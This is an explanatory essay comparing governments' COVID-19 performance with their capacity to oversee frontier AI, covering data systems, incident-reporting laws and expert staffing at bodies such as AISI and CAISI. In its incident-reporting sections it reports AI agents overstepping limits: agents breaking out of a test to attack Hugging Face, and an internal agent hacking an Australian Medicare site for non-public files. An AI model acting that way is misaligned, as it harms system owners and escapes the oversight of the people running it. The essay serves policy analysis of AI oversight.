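If competence is general, a state with capable officials and good coordination should do well at both managing a pandemic and overseeing AI. Researchers at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government found that preparedness for COVID-19 depended more on a state's overall condition than on its crisis plans. Countries where central and local government already had a trusting working relationship generally did better. This fits the statistical finding that government effectiveness predicted deaths better than emergency planning did.

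Mazzucato and Kattel try to explain where this kind of competence comes from. They borrow the idea of dynamic capabilities from business theory, where it means an organisation's ability to change what it does as circumstances change. *The dynamic capabilities of county-level government in China* divides this ability into sensing opportunities, seizing them by bringing resources together, and reorganising those resources. Mazzucato and Kattel argue that a government in a pandemic needs four capacities:

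- to adapt and learn;
- to match public services to what citizens need;
- to keep the production of essential goods, such as masks and ventilators, resilient;
- to govern data and digital platforms.

In their view, many governments weakened these capacities through "new public management", a movement that began in the 1980s and brought private-sector methods, including outsourcing, into government. A department that outsources a task can lose the people who understand it, and may then be unable to write a good contract for it. They cite Britain's troubled Ventilator Challenge, a 2020 scheme to get more ventilators made. By contrast, Germany and South Korea could test many people because they had public laboratories and industries able to supply the equipment and chemicals. By the same argument, a government that relies on AI companies to report what their models can do may have nobody who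 can check those reports.

The evidence for this theory is thin. Mazzucato and Kattel published in August 2020, before most of the pandemic's deaths and before mass vaccination, and they chose their examples after seeing how countries had done. They link New Zealand's success, for example, to a decision to bring outsourced work back into government, but being a remote group of islands may also explain it.

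Competence also varied within countries. Mazzucato and Kattel describe India's national response as a failure in many ways, but they praise the state of Kerala, which had invested in health care for years. Taiwan and Vietnam were good at preventing infections, yet a high share of the people who caught the virus died. A government's performance could differ at least as much between handling a pandemic and overseeing AI as it did between parts of the same pandemic response.

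Some governments are nevertheless relying on general crisis arrangements for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) presents China's existing emergency system as a foundation for managing AI risks. China's Emergency Response Law covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery for emergencies in general. Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, also leaves AI incidents to the existing crisis framework. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) warns that without a separate plan, Australian officials could fall back on cyberattack procedures that do not suit an AI crisis. The article says China is the only country with a national AI crisis plan.

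### Or is it specific to a task?

Much of what went well in 2020 came from practice with similar problems. Asian countries that had dealt with SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, were quick to track infections and limit travel. Kerala had procedures left over from an outbreak of the Nipah virus. If competence comes from this sort of practice, a country's COVID-19 record is a poor guide to how it will handle AI, and its record in regulating other technologies may be a better one.

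Even experience with one coronavirus did not reliably prepare governments for the next. Krakovna notes that institutions learned some useful lessons from SARS but failed to apply them to COVID-19, which behaved differently and could spread from people without symptoms. Frontier AI models differ from COVID-19 far more than SARS did.

AI regulators have also had little time to practise. *Dynamic capabilities of public sector organisations*, a study of forest and land fires in the Indonesian province of Riau, concludes that recurring crises force public bodies to build dynamic capabilities, beginning with a period in which they discover what they cannot do. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* notes that organisations in other dangerous fields built trust and learned to work together over decades. Disasters usually bring about such coordination, but AI governance needs it before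 one happens.

Germany's experience suggests that some skills carry over from one kind of emergency to another. Mazzucato and Kattel report that two decades of managing floods and influenza had given the country emergency plans and risk analyses for floods and pandemics by 2013. Floods and viruses have little in common, so any skills that carried over were probably in planning and coordination. Those skills would also be useful in an AI emergency, but they would not help anyone judge whether a model was dangerous. Experience with other emergencies is therefore more likely to help a state decide, act and secure cooperation than notice and understand a technical problem.

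### Or is it the ability to mobilise?

A government that plans badly may still react strongly once a danger is obvious. Martin calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, from the Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". He noticed it because many people, including him, had been too pessimistic. In early March 2020, most of Europe thought full lockdowns were impossible. Governments imposed them within weeks, and R fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. One forecast from 1 March put eventual deaths at 190 to 760 million. Within a few months, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%. Part of the error came from early data that exaggerated how many patients would need hospital treatment, but forecasters also underestimated how strongly governments and the public would react.

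A late reaction works only if the problem grows slowly enough. Martin points out that the same response would have easily contained a virus with an initial R of 1.5 to 2, but not one with an R of 8. Suppose a lockdown cuts R from 3 to 0.7, so that cases fall. The same proportional cut would take R from 8 to about 1.9, so cases would still nearly double with every round of infection.

Martin imagines AI following a similar course, with small disasters and official reassurances followed by a sudden wave of bans and restrictions, either just before the crisis or too late. Governments would need enough time to act between the first unmistakable signs of danger and the worst of the damage. They would also need a useful order to give. In 2020, any government able to enforce a stay-at-home order could issue one, but only a government with authority over an AI developer can order it to stop training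 a model.

Disasters have often prompted new international institutions. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) cites the Chernobyl accident, which led to international agreement on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to new rules for banks. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* warns that learning through disasters becomes more dangerous as AI's potential harms grow and the time to respond shrinks.

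A crisis may create the will to mobilise, but officials still have to use the organisations they already have. Mazzucato and Kattel found that in 2020 governments tended to fall back on familiar routines. Britain tried to outsource much of its response, while Germany and Singapore relied on public bodies.

### The debate among AI safety writers

Krakovna's post is about a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world gradually. On the definition she uses, world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. A slow takeoff should give institutions time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered the same opportunities and that most institutions wasted them. People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. She doubts that a slow takeoff would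 be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

One critic replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for COVID-19 but would be fast enough for AI if governments had years to decide. The critic also thought that the reasons AI systems pursue the wrong goals would change little as the systems became more powerful, so lessons from weaker systems would still apply. Krakovna herself later found some hope in governments' response to the Omicron variant, which she believed was generally faster than their response to the original virus. This suggested that small AI disasters could teach governments to respond to warnings. But she also noted that Canada and the UK had banned travel when Omicron was already spreading inside their borders, so acting faster did not always mean choosing a measure that would work.

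Nate Soares, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), was more pessimistic. In 2021 he had urged colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Although a pandemic had just killed millions and the research had few supporters and little money behind it, he wrote that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments would not restrict this research, Soares saw little reason to expect them to restrain AI, which has enormous economic interests behind it.

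One optimist replied that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the first is harder, so COVID-19 is only one piece of evidence. Others, on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the Y2K computer bug, unsecured Soviet weapons and asteroids. Another reader there had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and found it easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a much harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

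Soares's example is weak evidence about state capacity. The US government could have stopped funding gain-of-function research whenever it chose, and in May 2025 President Trump ended or suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind by executive order. That the government hadn't acted by 2022 is therefore evidence of its judgement at the time and of how little influence the campaigners had. His point about economic interests is stronger, and the optimists offer no example that counters it, because hardly anyone stood to profit from the Y2K bug or an asteroid.

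In another exchange in 2022, AI safety writers discussed why some countries had responded well at the start of the pandemic. One participant, who had seen government decision-making at first hand, listed five factors:

- a well-informed adviser close to politicians when they started to panic;
- previous experience with SARS;
- whether people trusted institutions or their neighbours' opinions;
- technological capacity;
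- the government's ability to do many things in a short time.

This participant thought the advice and the technology could be better for AI than they had been for COVID-19. Experience with SARS would be irrelevant, and the other two factors could go either way.

A more pessimistic participant replied that the successes of Taiwan and others offer little hope if they depended on things that will be missing for AI. This participant also thought COVID-19 was an easier problem, because people have long experience of epidemics, masks are cheap, and a virus cannot plan against the people trying to stop it. The optimist answered that with COVID-19 too, many policymakers had not understood exponential growth, some until a year into the pandemic. The optimist also argued that good early responses were not far from what governments normally do, so other governments could have managed them. AI might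 also threaten the power of states, which COVID-19 mostly did not, and that could make governments take it more seriously.

The pessimist has the stronger argument about experience. Mazzucato and Kattel also credit SARS with preparing Asian governments, and no state has experienced an AI emergency on that scale. Having the right adviser is partly luck, so it is a poor predictor of which countries will do well. Trust, technological capacity and speed of execution are more useful predictors because researchers can look for them before an emergency begins.

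## Did good data systems help, and what can governments see of AI?

A positive test slows an epidemic only if somebody acts on the result. A doctor or laboratory must detect the case and report it to a public health authority. The authority then links the report to other records, such as the person's address, recent travel or contacts, and officials use this information to call those contacts or change a national rule. A failure at any step wastes the work done before it, so a country could test many people and still trace few of their contacts.

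Governments could require case reports by law. England made COVID-19 a notifiable disease in March 2020, which obliged doctors to report suspected cases and laboratories to report positive tests.

### Systems that worked

Taiwan was especially good at linking records. Its national health insurance covers nearly everybody, and patients present an insurance card when they see a doctor. In January 2020, the insurer and the immigration agency combined their records in a single day, according to Wang, Ng and Brook in the medical journal *JAMA* that March. Doctors could then see whether a patient had recently been somewhere with an outbreak. Officials also searched the insurance records for people with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza, and retested them for COVID-19. One of the 113 had the virus.

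Nobody can say how many infections this prevented, because Taiwan is an island and also restricted entry early. The job took only a day because both databases already existed and covered almost the whole population, and a country without them could not have built them in time.

Britain's best data came from a survey by the Office for National Statistics, which began sending swabs to randomly chosen households in April 2020, whether or not anyone there felt ill. Ordinary case counts depend on who comes forward for testing, so a government that doubles the number of tests may find nearly twice as many cases even though the epidemic has not grown. Random sampling avoids this problem because participants do not select themselves. The office's first estimate was that about 0.27% of people in England, excluding those in hospitals and care homes, had the virus in late April and early May.

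Britain also used its health service to find out which drugs worked. In the RECOVERY trial, led by Oxford University, hospital doctors enrolled patients with a short online form, and a computer randomly assigned each patient to a drug or to usual care. Researchers followed the patients through hospital reports and national health records. The first patient joined on 19 March 2020, and by 16 June the team had announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those who got the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who got usual care, so the drug prevented about one death for every eight of these patients treated.

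The benefit was smaller for patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, of whom 23.3% died with dexamethasone and 26.2% without it. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, chance could easily have hidden a difference of three percentage points. RECOVERY could detect it because 176 hospitals belonged to one system and used the same form, which gave the trial nearly 3,900 patients for this comparison.

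Good data did not make Britain's pandemic response a success. The government had the infection survey's results when it put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant.

### Systems that broke

Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, the same country lost 15,841 positive cases in a spreadsheet. Public Health England was loading results from commercial laboratories into an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a file was full after about 1,400 cases, and the rest were left out. People who tested positive still got their results, but contact tracers did not get their names until days later.

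The economists Fetzer and Graeber compared areas that had lost many cases with areas that had lost few, and estimated that the error led to more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 deaths. They assumed that the areas would otherwise have had similar outcomes, which is reasonable because the error was accidental but cannot be confirmed. Even if the true figures are much lower, a fault in one file did serious harm in a country with some of the world's best pandemic research.

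In the United States, each state ran its own reporting. Some counted the people tested, others counted samples, and several combined antibody tests, which detect past infections, with tests for current ones. A rise in one state's numbers could come from more infections, more testing or a change in what the state counted. For much of the first year, anyone who wanted a national count of tests turned to the COVID Tracking Project, a group of volunteers organised by *The Atlantic* magazine who copied figures from state websites every day.

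### How much countries could detect

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the epidemic each country's official figures captured. It divided reported cases by IHME's estimate of all infections, and did the same for deaths.

By the end of 2021, official counts had captured about 5% of the world's infections and 39% of its COVID-19 deaths. The shares were 28% and 75% in the high-income region, and 0.45% and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. Most governments were therefore making decisions with data that covered a small and unrepresentative part of the pandemic.

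Countries with higher scores on the GHS Index detected a larger share of their infections and deaths. After adjustment for income, a 10% higher score (55 instead of 50, for example) was associated with a 14.9% higher detection rate for infections (about 23% instead of 20%, for example) and a 10.6% higher rate for deaths. The association with detecting infections grew stronger as the pandemic went on.

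The index's "risk environment" category, which includes the effectiveness of government, predicted detection rates better than its category for detection and reporting. A 10% higher score for risk environment went with a 27% higher detection rate, compared with 4% for detection and reporting. The comparison is rough, because a 10% difference may be a bigger step in one category than in another. Laboratories clearly mattered, since countries with moderate to high laboratory capacity detected about twice as large a share of infections as countries with none.

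These results depend on IHME's model. If it overestimates infections in poor countries, their detection rates will look too low, and the index will look like a better predictor than it is. The scores also come from the index's 2021 edition, and some countries had built laboratories in response to the pandemic by then. To address both problems, Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with testing rates, which don't depend on a model, and with the 2019 scores.

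### Who reports an AI incident?

Doctors have little reason to hide a case of COVID-19, but an AI company that reports an incident is usually admitting its own mistake to a regulator that may fine it and to customers who may leave.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-weight models. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). In much of the world, a company may not have to tell a government about such an event, depending on where it happens and how much harm it does.

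In the EU, companies whose models pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

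California's law, SB 53, also focuses on severe harm. As passed in 2025, it requires developers to report, for example, a loss of control over a model if this causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

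These laws are like a rule requiring doctors to report only the patients who die. Mild cases are useful to know about because the next one may be worse, and the same is true when an AI model escapes a test and does little damage.

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed laws on the subject, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them.

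| Place | Duty to report AI incidents, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU | In force for models with systemic risk; the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| China | In force |
| California | In force since January 2026, for severe incidents |
| New York | Passed, and due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | Passed |
| UK | Voluntary commitments by developers |
| Australia | No dedicated AI safety law; the government plans one for 2027 |

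British MPs have been pressing for more than voluntary commitments. In September 2026, the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask developers whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour and failing human control (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

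A regulator can also request information directly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, how many incidents they had had and which parts of the EU were affected. A health ministry that had to ask hospitals in November how many patients they had admitted since the summer would have serious trouble managing an epidemic. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. They complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check them.

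### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, but this time it retrieved both public and non-public files.

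Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check, and confirmed on 15 September that the website had a security hole. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

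OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Still, the delay was long enough for a more harmful agent to do a lot of damage. The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. Australian officials were slow too, but if they had passed the email on immediately, the office would have heard only nine days sooner.

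On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack and the risks of AI agents. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not report it until seven weeks after the notice.

The government made the breach public in late September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

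Services Australia should have been well placed to notice the intrusion, because it handles the whole population's health claims and ran the national vaccination register during the pandemic. Yet it learned of it from the company responsible. Despite its excellent patient records, it has also been slow to tell others about its own failures. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it took 50 or more days after learning of a data breach to report it to the privacy regulator in 117 of 165 cases, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

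### What computing records can reveal

Governments could learn something about AI without relying on developers, because training a frontier model takes a vast amount of computing power. Developers often rent it from cloud companies, which keep records for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies identify their largest customers and keep records of their computing use for regulators, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

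If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) and each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the total is roughly 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The cloud company knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and it can probably tell from how the hardware is running whether the customer is training a model or only using one.

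Such records would not show what a model could do. Heim and colleagues explain that a cloud company cannot currently verify which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test without direct access to the customer's code and data. A customer might also disguise its work or move it to a country with looser rules. Some leading developers own their data centres or have very close ties to the companies that do, so the company keeping the records would not always be independent of the developer.

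The United States had begun to build part of such a system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, told cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Computing records would not have helped with the Medicare breach either. The agent's run was one of billions, and the amount of computing it used would not have made it stand out.

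### METR's access to Anthropic

The most important information about a frontier model is often in its developer's own test results, research logs and plans. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic's. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because a company whose models help to build their successors may progress faster than regulators can follow.

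The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, but called this estimate very uncertain.

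Outsiders can examine the test scores but not most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

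This matters more than it would for a simple measurement, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Doctors who doubted the dexamethasone result could look at the deaths in each group of patients, but readers who doubt METR's interpretation can't check the hidden evidence.

The access was still useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. The evaluators could form this view because they had read the private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data.

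METR, however, is not a government. On 27 November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused to hand over the full report in a letter of 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for withholding information from the public do not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

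Byrne's argument is stronger, and health data offer a precedent. Medical records are at least as sensitive as a company's research plans, yet approved researchers can use them under strict rules. The RECOVERY team followed patients through national records without making anybody's medical history public. But a leaked research method could be worth billions to a competitor, so a government would need much better security than a typical health researcher has.

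### Does a country with good health data have a head start?

Very little of a good health data system carries over directly to governing AI. Taiwan could link its records in a day because public bodies already held them. No government holds a comparable database of AI training runs, test results or agents' actions, and building one would require the companies' cooperation or a law compelling it. Australia had the vaccination register and the insurance claims, but it learned about an AI agent on its own website from an email.

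Some of this experience could be useful for governing AI. Staff who have run a system for notifiable diseases know how to write a definition that catches mild cases, set a reporting deadline and make sure somebody reads the reports at weekends. They also know that a count of voluntary reports is a poor measure of how common something is. A regulator could borrow the infection survey's method and examine a random sample of a company's agent runs to estimate how often agents ignore their instructions.

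Random samples work badly for rare events, though. If one run in ten million ends in a break-in, a sample of 100,000 runs has about a 1% chance of including one. To find such rare events, a government depends on the company's own monitoring, and OpenAI took almost two months to record the Medicare breach.

Good general administration may be more useful for governing AI than good data systems, since the GHS Index's risk environment category predicted detection better than its detection systems category did. A well-run government is more likely to pass a workable reporting law and act on the reports it receives. But it also needs access to the companies' data, and in late 2026 the EU has a stronger legal claim to that data than Taiwan, Australia or Britain do, however good their hospital records are.

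## How much did expertise inside government matter, and do AI agencies have it?

A government that obtains AI companies' data still needs people who can interpret it. In the pandemic, employing experts was not enough. The size of a country's epidemiology workforce had almost no correlation with its excess deaths, probably because experts also need working laboratories, budgets and leaders who listen to them. The United States, South Korea and Britain all had very good scientists in January 2020, but the countries differed greatly in what those scientists were able to do.

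### America's faulty test kits

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had more than 10,000 staff and decades of experience with outbreaks. Its scientists designed a COVID-19 test within two weeks of Chinese researchers publishing the virus's genome, and in early February 2020 the agency began sending kits to state and local laboratories.

The test looked for three stretches of the virus's genes. Laboratories also had to run it on a sample containing no virus, which should come back negative. In many laboratories that sample came back positive, so staff could not tell whether a patient's positive result was real. They had to keep sending samples to the CDC in Atlanta and wait days for an answer. On 26 February, the CDC told them they could run the test without one of its three components.

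CDC scientists later found that synthetic viral material had contaminated one component of the test kits, and that another had a design flaw that let its ingredients react with each other. According to an internal review obtained by NPR, a last check before release had suggested that the kits could fail a third of the time, but the agency sent them out anyway. The failure was in manufacturing and quality control, so having thousands of capable epidemiologists did not help. Few other laboratories could fill the gap, because the Food and Drug Administration required them to get its authorisation before using their own tests, a rule it relaxed only on 29 February.

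### South Korea's disease agency

South Korea responded badly to a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then gave its disease agency higher-ranking leadership, more outbreak investigators and a stronger laboratory. In December 2019, the agency's specialists rehearsed their response to an imaginary family who came back from China with an unknown pneumonia.

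On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials met more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station and asked them to develop tests quickly. The government approved the first company's test a week later. Companies made the kits, and a government laboratory checked whether they worked.

Reuters reported in mid-March that South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while the United States had run about 60,000 tests. The United States has more than six times as many people, so South Korea had done about 30 times as much testing per head, even though the two countries had confirmed their first cases at almost the same time.

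The agency's director, Jeong Eun-kyeong, had worked on the MERS outbreak and run the agency since 2017. Ministers let her lead the daily briefings, and in September 2020 they made the agency independent of the health ministry and increased its staff from 907 posts to 1,476. South Korea's early success came partly because the first people infected were young, but their age cannot explain how quickly the tests appeared.

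### Britain's scientists

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first met about the virus on 22 January 2020, two months before the first lockdown. Its members included some of the world's leading epidemic modellers. Even so, the Office for National Statistics found that England had the highest excess mortality in Europe in the first half of 2020.

Part of the problem was that the advisers had little capacity for testing and contact tracing to draw on. SAGE's minutes for 18 February record that Public Health England could cope with five new cases a week, which meant isolating about 800 contacts. The group thought this capacity might be increased to 50 cases a week. But in an epidemic that doubles every four days, weekly cases grow from five to more than 50 in about two weeks, so the larger capacity would soon have been exceeded too. On 12 March, the government stopped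 testing most people with symptoms outside hospital.

British ministers mostly followed their scientists' advice in early March 2020, though they put off some restrictions that the scientists recommended later. Two House of Commons committees concluded in 2021 that official scientific advisers had proposed the slow, gradual approach of early March, and that their advice had suffered from groupthink. Listening to experts helps only if they are right, and a government is more likely to discover their mistakes if it also consults people who disagree with them, such as scientists from countries that are doing better.

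### From one researcher to more than a hundred

The British government had to build its AI expertise almost from nothing. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce (later AISI), wrote in its first progress report in September 2023 that when he arrived in June, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April.

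Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. In his second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years by the end of October and said the research team had tripled in capacity.

Hogarth half-seriously offered these totals as a metric for state capacity in frontier AI, but they measure only how much experience a government has hired. A team can reach 150 years by hiring 30 people with five years each, and the total does not show whether they have the computers they need or whether any of them has run a laboratory. The recruits were not beginners, though. In early 2024, the AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers with more than 165 years of experience between them, or about seven years each. That spring, it had more than 30 technical researchers.

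The UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models by July 2026, according to the annual report of the UK science department, DSIT (2026). The institute lists funding of £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1 billion worth of public computing. If each of 100 technical staff cost £150,000 a year, they would take less than a quarter of the annual budget, leaving the rest for policy staff, grants and testing.

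### How AISI hired them

The British civil service normally fills jobs through open competition, which takes time. AI companies often take a recruit from application to first day in a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it.

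The commission tried a new method for AISI, called "Class Approvals". AISI could hire a small number of people for agreed types of role without applying for each exemption separately, as long as it put them through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly on its hires. The commission raised the limit on hires as it gained confidence in the process, and has since extended the method to other public bodies.

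Exemptions of this kind carry a risk of favouritism, so the Civil Service Commission publishes the more senior appointments. Its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing, appointed for 24 months. Fixed terms make it easier to hire people who would not want a career in government, but AISI then has to keep replacing them. An institute whose staff leave every two years would have few people who remember its last emergency, whereas South Korea's disease agency could draw in 2020 on people who remembered the 2015 MERS outbreak.

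AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Not every role needs security vetting, but according to the institute, the highest level of clearance usually requires at least ten years' recent residence in Britain, so a researcher who moves from California may have to wait a long time to do the most secret work.

### Is pay the obstacle?

One common explanation for the shortage of experts in government is that AI companies pay far more. In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised research posts at about £65,000 to £145,000, while leading American companies advertised research salaries of more than $300,000, plus shares. In 2026, the institute's advertisement for its top job, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500. Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* reported that the science department was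 offering up to £174,000 for a director general to run all its work on AI and other emerging technology.

Yet AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff at these rates, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as effective at bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. So a government can hire such people without matching what companies pay.

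AISI's record is evidence that experts will take a large pay cut for this work, but it is weak evidence about whether they would accept normal government pay. AISI tops up an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", and for the best-paid research posts in 2025 the allowance was worth more than the salary. Without it, those jobs would have paid less than £70,000.

The institute also had other attractions that are hard to copy. Its researchers can examine models before the public sees them and advise a government that is interested in the results. Google DeepMind and several strong universities are in or near London, so many recruits did not have to move. The figures also omit people who turned AISI down or left for a company after a year.

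Slow hiring may be as serious an obstacle as low pay. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warns that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a national security crisis, and no way to bring in outsiders fast enough. Federal hiring usually takes months, and staff need security clearances. Higher salaries would not shorten either process, so an agency that paid well would still lose candidates to companies that hire faster.

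### America's small testing centre

CAISI has had less money and less stability than AISI, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. If it spent all of that on staff at $250,000 each, including benefits and office costs, it could employ 40 people and would have nothing left for computing. ABC News reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

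CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the much larger agency to which CAISI belongs, has been doing both jobs. Other staff have also left.

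A new director needs time to learn which developers cooperate, what the staff can do and which tests are worth repeating. Nobody in charge of CAISI in 2026 has had that time. Officials recently asked the centre to begin reporting informally to the White House, which may bring it more money and attention, though at some risk to its independence.

AISI has changed its leaders too, but most of them stayed in or near government. Its former director, Ollie Ilott, became the science department's interim head of AI in August 2025. His stand-in, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to his government biography, *Interim Director*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, stepped back for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*,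 2026). By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. This is a lot of change for a three-year-old organisation, but those who left their posts can still tell their successors what they learned.

### Europe and Asia

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them examined frontier models. The office also drafts guidance, enforces the law and promotes the use of AI in European industry, so its headcount isn't directly comparable with AISI's 100 or so technical staff.

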